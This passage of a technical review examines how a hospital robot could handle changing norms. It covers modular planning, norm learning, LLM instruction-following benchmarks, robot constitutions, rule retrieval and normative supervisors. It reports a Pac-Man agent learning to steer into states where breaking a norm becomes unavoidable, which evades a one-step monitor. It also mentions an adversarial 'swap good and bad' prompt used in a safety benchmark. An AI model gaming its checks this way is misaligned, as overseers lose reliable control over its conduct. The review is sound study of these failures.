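Over five years, the hospital will add norms, drop some and reword others, and builders will move its walls, so the robot's stored policies will have to change too. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues write that their modular design is "advantageous for long-term human-robot interaction". One plausible reason is that a new norm affects only the modules it belongs to, so the robot can keep the others. Their experiments timed fixed sets of norms, so this advantage is untested, but it is easy to count how many modules a change would affect.

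### Counting the modules to rebuild

Suppose the hospital adds a 21st norm that can be active together with 5 of the others. If at most two norms are ever active together, the robot needs one module for the new norm alone and one for each of the 5 pairs, so up to 6. If at most three can be active together, there are also up to 10 groups that combine the new norm with two of the five, which makes 16. In general, a norm that overlaps d others needs at most

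1 + d + d(d − 1) ÷ 2 + …

new modules, with one term for each possible group size. If the hospital later changes the norm's penalty, the robot has to solve the same modules again. If the hospital drops the norm, the robot only has to delete them.

Other changes affect every module. A norm that applies everywhere, such as a ban on recording patients' voices, must be added to each one. A new wing or task also changes them all, because every module is built on the task MDP.

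| Change | Modules to solve if at most two of the 20 norms overlap | Modules to solve if at most three overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A new norm that overlaps five others | 6 | 16 |
| A new norm that applies everywhere | 211 | 1,351 |
| A new wing or a new task | 211 | 1,351 |

At about a second per module, the robot can solve even 1,351 modules in 23 minutes while it charges. If the hospital made five small changes a month for five years, the robot would solve 1,800 modules, which is half an hour of computing in total.

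This takes little computation, but that isn't a reason to use modules. If the norms only add penalties, re-solving a single MDP with all the penalties takes about a second after any of these changes.

Modules save time if each norm has a two-valued status. Adding the 21st norm then means solving one module of 2,000 states and five of 4,000, which takes about 22 seconds. The full normative MDP would double to 2.1 billion states, and 100 rounds of value iteration would take 24 days.

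The robot also has to find out which existing norms the new one overlaps. For a 21st norm, the published algorithm would test about a million new groups, whereas a program that started with pairs would need only 20 tests to find the five it overlaps.

An engineer can reduce the rework needed for a new building by keeping the norms separate from the map. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) proposes writing norms in abstract terms so that the same set can apply in several domains, and notes that transferring a learned policy to a new domain is "not trivial". The hospital robot could keep the same privacy norm in the new wing, but it would need a new policy there.

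### Asking people about each place

A robot can solve a module in a second, but it first has to learn that a norm exists and when to activate it. The context tree described earlier is learned offline, so a new norm would require a new round of survey ratings.

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, had the humanoid robot Pepper learn norms by asking about them. They drove it manually through 10 places on a university campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each one, Pepper filmed its surroundings for 20 seconds and either named the type of place or announced that it was new. The experimenter typed in the correct answer. Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions, each about whether it was allowed to do a randomly chosen action there. The six possible actions included talking loudly, watching and walking.

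Pepper recognised four of the five places whose type it had seen before, and correctly identified four of the other five as new. Learning a place took about 58 seconds and the questions took another 10, so the whole test took roughly 11 minutes, not counting the drives. Pepper never acted on the norms; Ayub and Wagner leave that to future work.

Pepper stores each answer as an interval between 0 (not permitted) and 1 (permitted). If the first answer is "no", the interval is [0, 0], and if it is "yes", the interval is [1, 1]. In the first library, the experimenter said talking quietly was not allowed. In the second, the experimenter said it was, so the interval became [0, 0.5]. The interval still leans towards "no", although the two answers deserve equal weight.

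The published results cover 24 of the 30 combinations of action and type of place. Since Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, it could have repeated at most six, and exactly six of the intervals show contradictory answers. Every repeated question therefore got a different answer the second time. The experimenter based the answers on earlier studies and may have varied them to show how the intervals change. But if two real libraries differ this much, "library" is too broad a context, and the robot needs separate norms for each library.

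Dividing contexts more finely gives the robot more questions to ask. The 144 contexts suggested earlier, each with six actions, require 864 questions. At three per visit, the robot would need 288 visits, and it would still have only one person's opinion on each norm.

### Learning what belongs to whom

People also state norms without being asked, often by telling someone off. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns from such remarks. If a robot picks up a mug and someone calls out "Don't, that's Casey's!", it can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it must not pick up this mug, and that it must not pick up Casey's things in general.

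The system learns general rules from both examples and direct instructions. When it is given an example of a forbidden action, it starts with a rule that has no conditions, then adds conditions until the rule still forbids that action but forbids few of the actions people have allowed. It treats direct instructions in a similar way, because someone who says "Don't touch my stuff" may leave out "while I'm using it".

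A prohibition can also reveal who owns something. The system uses Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) ÷ P(forbidden)

Suppose a robot is 30% sure that a mug has an owner, and its only rule is not to throw away owned things. If someone forbids it to throw the mug away, the probability of an owner rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1. Now suppose the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things and is 50% sure that the mug is red. The probability that throwing the mug away is forbidden is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the same prohibition raises the probability of an owner only to 0.3 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.46.

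When a remark contradicts what the robot expected, either its rules or its beliefs about ownership may be wrong. The robot revises its rules only if more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with them. Otherwise, it updates its beliefs about ownership. A hospital robot would face the same choice after a policy change. With a threshold like this, it might respond to the first few corrections by changing its other beliefs before it revised the old rule.

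Tan and his co-authors tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks, three owners and three rules, and averaged the results over 100 trials. When the robot knew who owned each block and was told whether each action was allowed or forbidden for every block, the rules it learned were right in 99.5% of cases. When it was told this for only a quarter of the blocks and ownership was uncertain, the rules were right in 76% of cases, compared with 58% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. In another test, people corrected the robot as it worked. When told to throw away all 20 blocks, it made about 6 mistakes, whereas a robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 15.

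A video shows the system on a real robot, Baxter. One person stops it from throwing away a red object, and it then leaves the other red objects alone. When a second person claims one of them and repeats the order to discard it, the robot obeys. In a hospital, a visitor could get rid of a patient's belongings by claiming to own them. The system learns only prohibitions on its own actions, and it cannot represent borrowing, which depends on time. The three rules never changed during the simulations, so the tests measure how quickly the system learns norms but not how well it replaces them.

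### When does a voice count as low?

A norm's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. "Keep your voice low" may mean something different in a new ward or a new country. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents a control architecture that can adjust such meanings. The architecture uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a distance of 2 metres might count as "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2.

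The robot sorts what it observes by type of situation, such as work or socialising. Once it has enough observations of one type, it revises the meanings of the words in the rules for that type. Suppose "medium distance" is centred on 2 metres, but the people the robot sees chatting stand 1 metre apart on average. The robot shifts the centre of "medium" towards 1 metre and adjusts its width to the spread of the observations. It does not add rules or change prohibitions and obligations.

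Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested these revisions only in simulation, with two invented societies and 1,000 observations per run. In half of the 40 runs, the robot misread the situation 20% of the time. When it read every situation correctly, it made its first revision after 73 observations if it waited for 10 of the same type, and after 313 if it waited for 40. The estimated centres were close to the true ones by the last 200 observations, even in the runs where the robot misread situations.

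Each simulated society kept the same habits throughout. Because the method relies on recent observations, it should also follow gradual change. But it learns from what people do, not from what they approve of, so if night staff gradually become louder, the robot will raise its own "low" voice with them, even if the patients mind.

The researchers also tried SONAR with 25 people. Each person talked to a small Nao robot twice, once with its social rules and once without, for up to 10 minutes each time. Participants found the version with the rules more appropriate and enjoyable. The researchers switched off the adaptation for this trial because it needs many interactions with the same person, and each participant came only once. They have not yet assessed how well SONAR performs under a heavier computing load.

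If a robot stores modules, revising one common word could mean changing many of them. If 8 of the hospital's 20 norms mention a low voice and any two norms can overlap, 132 of the 211 modules contain at least one of those eight norms. SONAR avoids this because it works out the right volume when the robot speaks.

### Permissions that later statements override

Patients change their minds too. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, describe an agent that keeps track of what a person has allowed and forbidden. Before it carries out a plan, it checks whether the person would currently permit it. A permission fails in two cases:

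- The person later stated a prohibition that covers everything the permission covers.
- The person stated, at any time, a prohibition that covers the planned action but not the whole permission.

Applied to a patient called Karli, whose husband asks about her prescriptions, these rules give the following results:

| Karli's earlier statement | Karli's later statement | May the agent tell him? |
|---|---|---|
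| Do not share my medical records | You may tell my husband my prescriptions | Yes |
| You may tell my husband my prescriptions | Do not share my medical records | No |
| You may share my medical records | Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | No |
| Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | You may share my medical records | No |

In the last row, the specific prohibition stays in force after a later, broader permission. This is cautious, and Karli can still lift the prohibition by mentioning her husband. The agent also treats anything she hasn't permitted as forbidden. That is a good default for medical records, but a delivery robot could hardly do its job if it needed a stated permission for every movement.

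Adding a statement requires no recomputation, because the agent consults all the statements just before it acts. But the agent can only accept or reject a plan, and cannot weigh a small violation against a large benefit. The three-page paper gives one worked example and no experiments or running times.

New norms can also conflict with old ones in ways that nobody foresaw. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that adopt norms while running and check them one step at a time. In its example, a patient's family wants a care robot to leave the room as soon as they come in, and the doctor wants it to hold a device whenever asked. If both happen at once, the robot cannot comply, and because it doesn't look ahead, it can't avoid such situations. But an agent whose norms only forbid certain next actions can always comply,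 because it can wait. A hospital can therefore add prohibitions of this kind without creating a conflict between norms, but it needs to be more careful when adding duties. Even without conflicts, a robot with too many prohibitions may never deliver anything.

### Designing and recognising changing norms

In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, a 2016 conference paper, Huang, Ruan and colleagues analyse norms that change according to a fixed plan. In their dynamic normative system, the forbidden actions depend on the state of the world and on a "normative state", which changes as events unfold.

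Suppose a supplier can serve only one of two customers at a time, and both keep asking. Under a fixed norm that favours one customer, the supplier never serves the other. Without any norm, it may happen to ignore one of them for ever. A norm that alternates between the customers guarantees that both get served, but it needs a normative state that records whose turn it is.

Norm synthesis is the problem of deciding whether any normative system would make a group of agents achieve a given objective. For fixed norms, this is the NP-complete search for useful social laws mentioned earlier. Huang and colleagues prove that for dynamic norms it is EXPTIME-complete, or among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. In the worst case, the solution needs exponentially many normative states.

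Norm recognition is the problem of a newcomer who knows which normative systems are possible but not which one is in force, and who sees only part of what happens. It comes in two versions:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Will the newcomer find out which norms are in force, whatever it does? | Polynomial time |
| Is there some way for it to behave that would reveal them? | PSPACE-complete |

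A program answers the question about arbitrary behaviour by looking for two endless sequences of events that look the same to the newcomer but follow different norms. If it finds none, the newcomer is certain to recognise the norms eventually. The program must track sets of possible situations to find out whether some clever behaviour would work, and there can be exponentially many such sets.

For example, a new robot at a busy lift may not be able to tell whether the others take turns in a fixed order or by time of arrival. If everyone rejoins the queue in the same order, both norms produce the same order of service. The robot can cancel its request and ask again to change the order of arrival, then see whether the order of service also changes. The results assume that the newcomer has a complete list of possible normative systems, which a robot in a hospital is unlikely to have.

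### Evidence from long deployments

Robots have worked among people for much longer than any of these tests. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018) cites studies of robots in homes, in a hotel and, for two months, in an elementary school. The service robot in *Sobi* (2021) ran for 16 days, moving for 65.4 hours and covering 66.6 kilometres. Its developers assessed how reliably it worked and, in a separate study with 12 people, what users thought of it.

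*Learning on the Job* (2022) builds on a continuing study of a museum robot, which learns from visitors' reactions how to hold their attention. This aim differs from following norms, since a robot rewarded for attention might learn to interrupt people's conversations to get a reaction.

A brief search found no study that measured norm reasoning over a deployment of weeks or months, although one may exist. The claim that a modular design suits long service therefore rests on module counts like those above, not on observation. A hospital could test the claim by changing a few harmless norms, such as where the robot should wait at a ward door, on known dates. It would then record how long the robot takes to follow each new norm, how often it goes back to the old one, and how much staff time the corrections require.

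## Do language models remove the need to select norms?

Engineers could write the hospital's norms as ordinary text, instead of building automata or modules, and give them to a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions and propose actions. A vision-language model also accepts images. The robot could send it a camera picture, the current task and all 20 norms, and ask what to do next.

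Reading the norms takes a language model little computation. At 20 words each, 20 norms take up 400 words and 1,000 norms take up 20,000. Most language models compare each piece of text with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the rulebook at most quadruples the number of comparisons. This growth is polynomial, whereas going from 20 to 40 norms could multiply the number of states in a full normative MDP by a million.

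But a language model that reads every norm may still fail to work out what they imply together. In the earlier delivery example, it might read about both deadlines and still accept the nurse's specimen. A model that reads a rulebook and writes an answer of limited length performs a polynomial number of steps. Choosing between conflicting weighted norms is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, any such model must get some cases wrong. These errors are harder to notice than an exact planner running out of time or memory, because the model answers just as promptly when it is wrong.

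### How many instructions can a model follow at once?

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by having them write a business report that included up to 500 given words. In July 2025, the best model included 68% of the words when given all 500. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of such tests, reports that most mistakes were omissions when models were given many instructions. With 150 to 200 instructions, models also broke later instructions noticeably more often than early ones.

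These scores are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 post by a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, repeats the test with newer models, which included all 500 words. When given 5,000 words to include, GPT-5.5 included 99% and Claude Opus 4.7 about half. The post is not a formal paper, and Arize acknowledges that including a word is only one kind of instruction. Even a score of 99% means that about 50 of the 5,000 instructions were not followed, which would be a lot if they were safety rules.

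Other tests count only answers that break no rule at all. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint from July 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. The rules set the first word, the closing sentence and the number of paragraphs, and listed words to use or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table gives the share of answers without a violation for three of the models:

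| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 59% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 12% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Writing the rules as a list, a table or prose made no reliable difference. The steep fall is mostly a matter of multiplication. If a model follows each rule with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all n rules with probability

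pⁿ

Claude Sonnet 5 followed all 40 rules in 24% of its answers, which corresponds to a probability of p ≈ 0.965 of following any one rule. A model can therefore follow nearly every rule and still break at least one in most of its answers.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested whether failures really are independent. She gave 15 models up to 12 requirements at a time, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Failures were nearly independent, but each additional requirement also made the others slightly harder to meet. On average, the chance of meeting any one of k requirements was

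72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

With eight requirements, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. Multiplying 41% by itself eight times would give only 0.08%, but the averages mix strong models with weak ones. With seven or more requirements, GPT-5.5, the best model, met all of them less than half the time. Asking models to plan first did not help, and letting them correct their answers or try five times allowed them to handle only one or two more requirements. These results are from August 2026.

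In all these tests, every rule applies to every answer. In a hospital rulebook, most norms are inactive at any moment, so it is fairer to compare the number of rules in the tests with the size of the robot's active set than with the whole rulebook. Kutomanov's experiment, published in October 2026, supports this. He gave GPT-4o mini, an older model, a list of rules for replacing one word with another. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy at a moderate density of replacements, but only 18 or 19 at the full density. This suggests that the number of rules a model can handle depends on how often it has to use them.

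If three norms apply to each of the robot's decisions and the model follows each norm 99% of the time, the robot will violate about three norms per 100 decisions. That rate may be acceptable for norms about greetings, but not for norms that prevent injuries.

*AGENTIF* (2025) is a closer match to a hospital rulebook. This benchmark uses instructions from real applications, some of them conditional. The instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. Kutomanov reports that even the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of them completely. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting long instructions into shorter ones for separate subtasks, which is similar to planning in modules.

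### Does a rule mean the same among 56 others?

Rules that have no bearing on a case can still affect a model's judgment of it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether the conversations in 500 scenarios broke any of 57 simplified rules that OpenAI had written for its models. Each model judged every rule once in a separate request and once as part of the full set.

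In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and an AI system replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Given only the rule against giving regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the reply as a violation, but it found no violation when given all 57 rules.

Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two conditions, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. Liao and colleagues also found that the verdict on a whole set contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. The models had little trouble combining their conclusions, but they judged the individual rules differently when the others were present.

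The study can't show which verdicts were right, because it had no answer key. A model that sees a single rule may be too strict, and the surrounding rules can justify leniency. But models were also more lenient about the rule against acting outside an agreed scope, which a hospital would want its robot to apply consistently.

A robot could submit each rule separately, which takes 57 requests instead of one. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of rules, but at one second per request the robot would wait nearly a minute unless the requests ran in parallel. Each request also needs the rule's exceptions. Liao and colleagues included any rules that the tested rule referred to, along with general rules about how to apply the others. This resembles the dependency closure described earlier, but it follows only explicit references and stops after one step.

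Telling the models to go through the full set rule by rule made three of them more consistent and two less consistent. Training a model for consistency worked better, as did rewriting the rules to make their interactions explicit.

### Written constitutions for robots

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that a model receives with every request. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compares 339 of them. People wrote some, and a model generated the others from material such as science fiction and pictures of dangerous situations. The paper's ASIMOV benchmark describes or shows a situation and gives an instruction, such as to leave a kitchen with the stove on. The model decides whether the instruction violates the constitution, and the researchers compare its answer with people's judgments.

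They ran the test in two modes. In adversary mode, the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly. Correct answers then had to come mainly from the written rules. The scores are from March 2025, with Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
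| "Good person" rule with one round of amendments | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules based on science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 704 rules written by a model | 49,126 | 85.1% | 74.1% |
| 128 rules based on pictures, with ten rounds of amendments | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The last constitution had the highest average over both modes, 84.3%. In normal mode, though, length made little difference. Asimov's three laws did as well as 704 rules, and a very short constitution did best. Long constitutions helped mainly when the model's own values were unreliable. Sermanet and colleagues explain that a short rule about being good relies on the model's common sense, but a model can follow a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" without knowing what is good.

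This is only moderate evidence about length, because the constitutions also differed in origin and content. The benchmark also favours short rules in one respect, since it covers dangers that most people would recognise. A robot can't work out from common sense that a particular hospital bans trailers from the children's ward, so someone has to write that rule down.

The amendments in the table come from an automatic process in which a model repeatedly imagines a case where a rule gives the wrong result and adds a qualification to the rule. For instance, Asimov's ban on injuring people could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the process turns it into a duty to minimise harm. This puts the exception in the same text as the rule, where a reader is less likely to miss it. Five rounds of this raised the average score of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten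 rounds lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. Ten rounds also made the picture-based constitution 24 times as long, and the robot would have to process all of that text at every check.

Extra rules can cause false alarms too. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

### Recognising norms on camera

A model can fail even when given a single rule if it misjudges what it sees. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. In one part, the model receives a robot's physical limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and must point to suitable objects in a picture. In September 2025, the best model violated the limits in 38.6% of cases and the worst in 75%. The models had so few rules to remember that their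 main difficulty must have been applying them to the picture.

Video was also harder than text. The largest GPT, Gemini and Claude models correctly named the likely type of injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. On videos, accuracy in recognising risks was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Smaller models, which a robot could run on board without a long delay, generally did worse than large ones. More reasoning time and training on such limits both improved results.

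These models are no longer current. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a robot's model handles safety and uncertainty while carrying out a task. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims significant gains in following safety instructions, but this is the developer's own assessment. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't address what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover a hospital's local norms.

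Most of these tests are about danger, but *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests social norms in videos filmed from a participant's point of view. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping. The model has to choose the most appropriate action and a justification for it, and pick out all the socially sensible actions. The test is easier than a robot's job in one respect, because it supplies the possible answers, while a robot has to think of the relevant norms and actions itself.

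When a model misreads a scene, it may break many rules at once. In an earlier version of her study, Vasileva asked 10 vision-language models to select objects that met up to eight requirements. Unlike in the writing task, failures were strongly correlated, and a single factor, how well the model perceived the scene, explained 88% of the tendency to fail together. For models that perceived scenes accurately, additional requirements made almost no difference. A robot with a camera might therefore benefit more from better perception than from a shorter list of rules.

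### Fetching rules that match the scene

A robot can also give the model only the rules that seem relevant. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of texts and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. When the collection is a rulebook, this is a form of norm activation.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Driving with Regulation*, built such a system for cars:

1. A vision-language model describes the camera images, paying particular attention to whatever matters for the planned direction of travel, and writes a search query.
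2. A second program turns the query and each paragraph of the traffic rules into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
3. The program selects the closest paragraphs, then repeats the search within them and fetches the five closest sentences.
4. A language model decides which of these rules apply, separates legal requirements from safety advice, and checks each possible action against both.

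A common measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is the cosine similarity

(u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program can compute the rules' embeddings in advance. Even if it compares the query with every rule, the search grows only in proportion to their number.

The researchers tested the system on 30 written scenarios, with 76 combinations of scenario and action. GPT-4o judged all 76 correctly with retrieved rules and 82% correctly without them. Its final decisions were right in all 30 scenarios with the rules and in 76% without them. For example, Massachusetts lets drivers turn left on red from one one-way street into another, and the model got this wrong until it was given the rule. On real images from Boston and Singapore, the full system was right in 32 of 35 cases. It took 2 seconds to answer with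 explanations and 0.67 seconds without. In a road test, it ran while a person drove.

This is good evidence that models need local rules, but not that retrieval finds them reliably. The researchers looked for difficult scenarios in Boston's regulations and driving manual, so they knew that a relevant rule usually existed. They also didn't test the model with the whole collection in its prompt, which would have been practical because the collection was only a few chapters, twelve court cases and ten informal norms. No robot study seems to have compared all rules, retrieved rules and no rules yet. The 2025 survey *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* lists delays and invented content as remaining problems of the approach.

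Some indirect evidence suggests that selecting rules would help. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, models had to follow requirements scattered through a long conversation. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. The models could follow many of these requirements but had not kept track of them.

Leaving a language model to look up rules for itself is risky. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 31B broke the rule in 1.5% of office tasks where the user stated it and in 66.0% of those where it was in an internal document. A hospital should therefore have a program fetch the rules before every decision, whether or not the model asks for them.

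### Which rules does the search miss?

Similar wording is an unreliable sign of relevance. Suppose the robot is carrying medication at the door of room 12, a nurse is washing the patient, and an alarm is sounding. The program fetches the three closest rules, with these invented similarities:

| Rule | Similarity to the scene | Fetched? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not enter a patient's room while staff are washing the patient | 0.84 | Yes |
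| When delivering medication to a patient's room, announce yourself | 0.79 | Yes |
| In a patient's room, be quiet | 0.66 | Yes |
| A code blue suspends all access restrictions | 0.31 | No |

"Code blue" is the hospital term for a cardiac arrest, but the last rule mentions neither an alarm nor a door. Without this exception, the robot stays outside.

If the whole rulebook is in the prompt, the model has access to the exception but still has to connect it with the scene. Eliav found in July 2026 that current models could answer almost any direct question about a text of up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments), enough for around 2,000 short rules. But those questions named the item to look up, whereas NoLiMa, a 2025 test that Kutomanov summarises, used questions that shared no wording with the relevant passage. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their short-text scores, and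 GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Newer models may do better, but a robot's camera picture is closer to the second kind of question, because it doesn't name the rule that applies.

The search can also miss rules that don't resemble the current scene, such as the earlier duty to disinfect the wheels and the ban on trailers in a ward the robot hasn't reached yet. Cai and colleagues partly address this by including the planned direction in the query, but that covers only the next manoeuvre. A search also can't find a norm if the image description leaves out the fact that activates it.

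A program that retrieves a fixed number of sentences misses norms when more apply than it can retrieve. If eight norms apply in a patient's room and the program fetches five sentences, it misses at least three norms, however good the similarity scores are.

The safeguards described earlier also work with retrieval. Engineers can store each rule with its exceptions, add the robot's route and recent actions to the query, and keep norms against severe harm in every prompt. They can also check the model's plan with a separate program. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes such a system, which applies formal legal rules to planned actions before the robot carries them out and can accept new rules while the robot is running.

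## What other methods keep the cost down?

A robot can plan as if there were no norms and have a separate program check each action just before the robot carries it out. That program only has to work out whether a norm forbids the action now, which takes far less computation than preparing for every situation the robot might meet later. But it detects a violation only when the robot is about to commit it. Other methods add some foresight, which takes varying amounts of extra computation.

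### Checking the next action

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a checking program of this kind, which they call a normative supervisor. It works with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, meaning that the agent has learned from rewards, by trial and error, how good each action is in each situation. At every step:

1. The supervisor describes the current situation as a list of facts and adds the norms as rules of defeasible logic, which handles exceptions in linear time.
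2. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules, works out which actions the norms forbid or require.
3. The supervisor removes the actions that would break a norm.
4. The agent takes the best of the remaining actions.

In the earlier corridor example, driving fast had a value of 9.89 and driving slowly 9.45. The supervisor would remove fast driving wherever the speed limit is active, so the robot would drive slowly. The hospital would not have to decide how many points to deduct for speeding.

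Sometimes every available action breaks a norm. The supervisor then gives each action the score

norms obeyed − norms broken

and allows only the actions with the highest score. This treats all norms as equally important. If one action would injure someone and another would break the norms about quiet and speed, the supervisor would choose the injury.

The researchers tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which a character eats food pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a power pellet, the character can also eat ghosts, for 200 points each. The norm forbids this. An agent that had learned to eat ghosts played 100 games with the supervisor and 100 without:

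| Version | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without supervisor | 87% | 1,503.5 | 1.70 |
| With supervisor | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 |

The supervised agent lost the bonuses for ghosts, which had been worth about 340 points per game, but otherwise played at least as well as before.

The checks were also fast. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports a longer series of tests in which the prover rarely had more than 50 rules to process and took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 milliseconds at most. Choosing between actions that all broke a norm took 45.6 milliseconds on average. If 50 rules take 1.1 milliseconds and the time grows in proportion to the number of rules, 1,000 rules would take about 22 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a delivery robot.

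Even a supervisor can run faster with only the rules it currently needs. The maze is a grid of 20 by 11 cells, and the prover needs rules about which cells are within reach of each other. Neufeld and colleagues found it faster to generate these rules for the characters' current positions than to load the rules for every possible position.

The game also supplies all the facts, whereas a hospital robot may have to turn its camera or wait for a message to find out whether a norm applies. Because observation takes resources, the monitor in Criado's *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems* chooses which monitoring resources to use when it can't watch everything.

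### What does a one-step check overlook?

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose route crosses private property. The supervisor stops the car at the boundary, so it has to turn back and find another road, although it could have taken a permitted route from the start. The hospital robot with the trailer would have the same problem at the entrance to the children's ward.

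A supervised agent can also get stuck. In one test, Neufeld and colleagues forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets. Pac-Man could still win without entering them, but won only 13.9% of its games. One reason is that the prohibition created more places where ghosts could trap it. Another is that its policy had been trained without the prohibition and still ranked the forbidden move first. When the supervisor removed that move, the second-best action was sometimes to stand still, so Pac-Man waited until something changed or a ghost ate it.

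An agent that learns under supervision may even learn to reach situations in which it has to break a norm. In another version of the game, Pac-Man was allowed to eat any ghost once it had broken the norm. It broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. The supervisor had approved each step that led to these situations. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the rewards for the extra ghosts influenced Pac-Man's learning, so it ended up more and more often in places where it couldn't avoid eating one.

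### Training with the supervisor

To fix this, Neufeld also uses the supervisor during training. The agent receives a penalty whenever it breaks a norm. It learns separately how much each action will help with the task and how many penalties the action will lead to in the long run. When it acts, it considers only the actions with the fewest expected penalties and takes the one that is best for the task. The car in the example would learn to avoid the private road before reaching it.

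Neufeld tested this on a tiny version of Pac-Man with 15 cells and one ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

| What the agent learned | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| The task | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| The task and the norm | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| The task and the norm | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

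Learning alone left many violations, and the supervisor alone made the agent much worse at the game. Combining them gave the best results in both respects, except that Pac-Man accidentally ate one ghost when they collided over the power pellet. This is good evidence for combining foresight with a final check, although a hospital has many more norms and far more places to go.

Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies have the fewest expected violations. A hospital could therefore use the same penalty for every violation and still get a robot that puts its norms first. But this robot would never accept a small violation for a large benefit unless an explicit exception allowed it.

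Running a theorem prover at every training step takes time. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024), a program avoids this by listing every combination of the facts that the norms mention, counting the violations for each possible action and storing the results before training. For a small game about a travelling merchant, this took 0.484 seconds. Training for 3,000 games then took about 0.02 seconds instead of 4.5.

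The number of checks in this preparation grows exponentially with the number of facts. Twenty yes-or-no facts and 6 actions require about 6.3 million checks, or nearly 2 hours at 1.1 milliseconds each. Thirty facts would take 82 days. Adding norms about the same facts lengthens each check but doesn't add more, so the method suits a robot with many norms about a few features of its surroundings. Neufeld suggests leaving out combinations of facts that never occur, which could eliminate many of the checks.

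In one version of the merchant's game, the agent could break a norm by crossing a dangerous area now, or avoid it and have to cross two others later. It learned to accept one violation to prevent two. A supervisor that checks only the next action would have kept the agent out of the first area, leading to two violations later.

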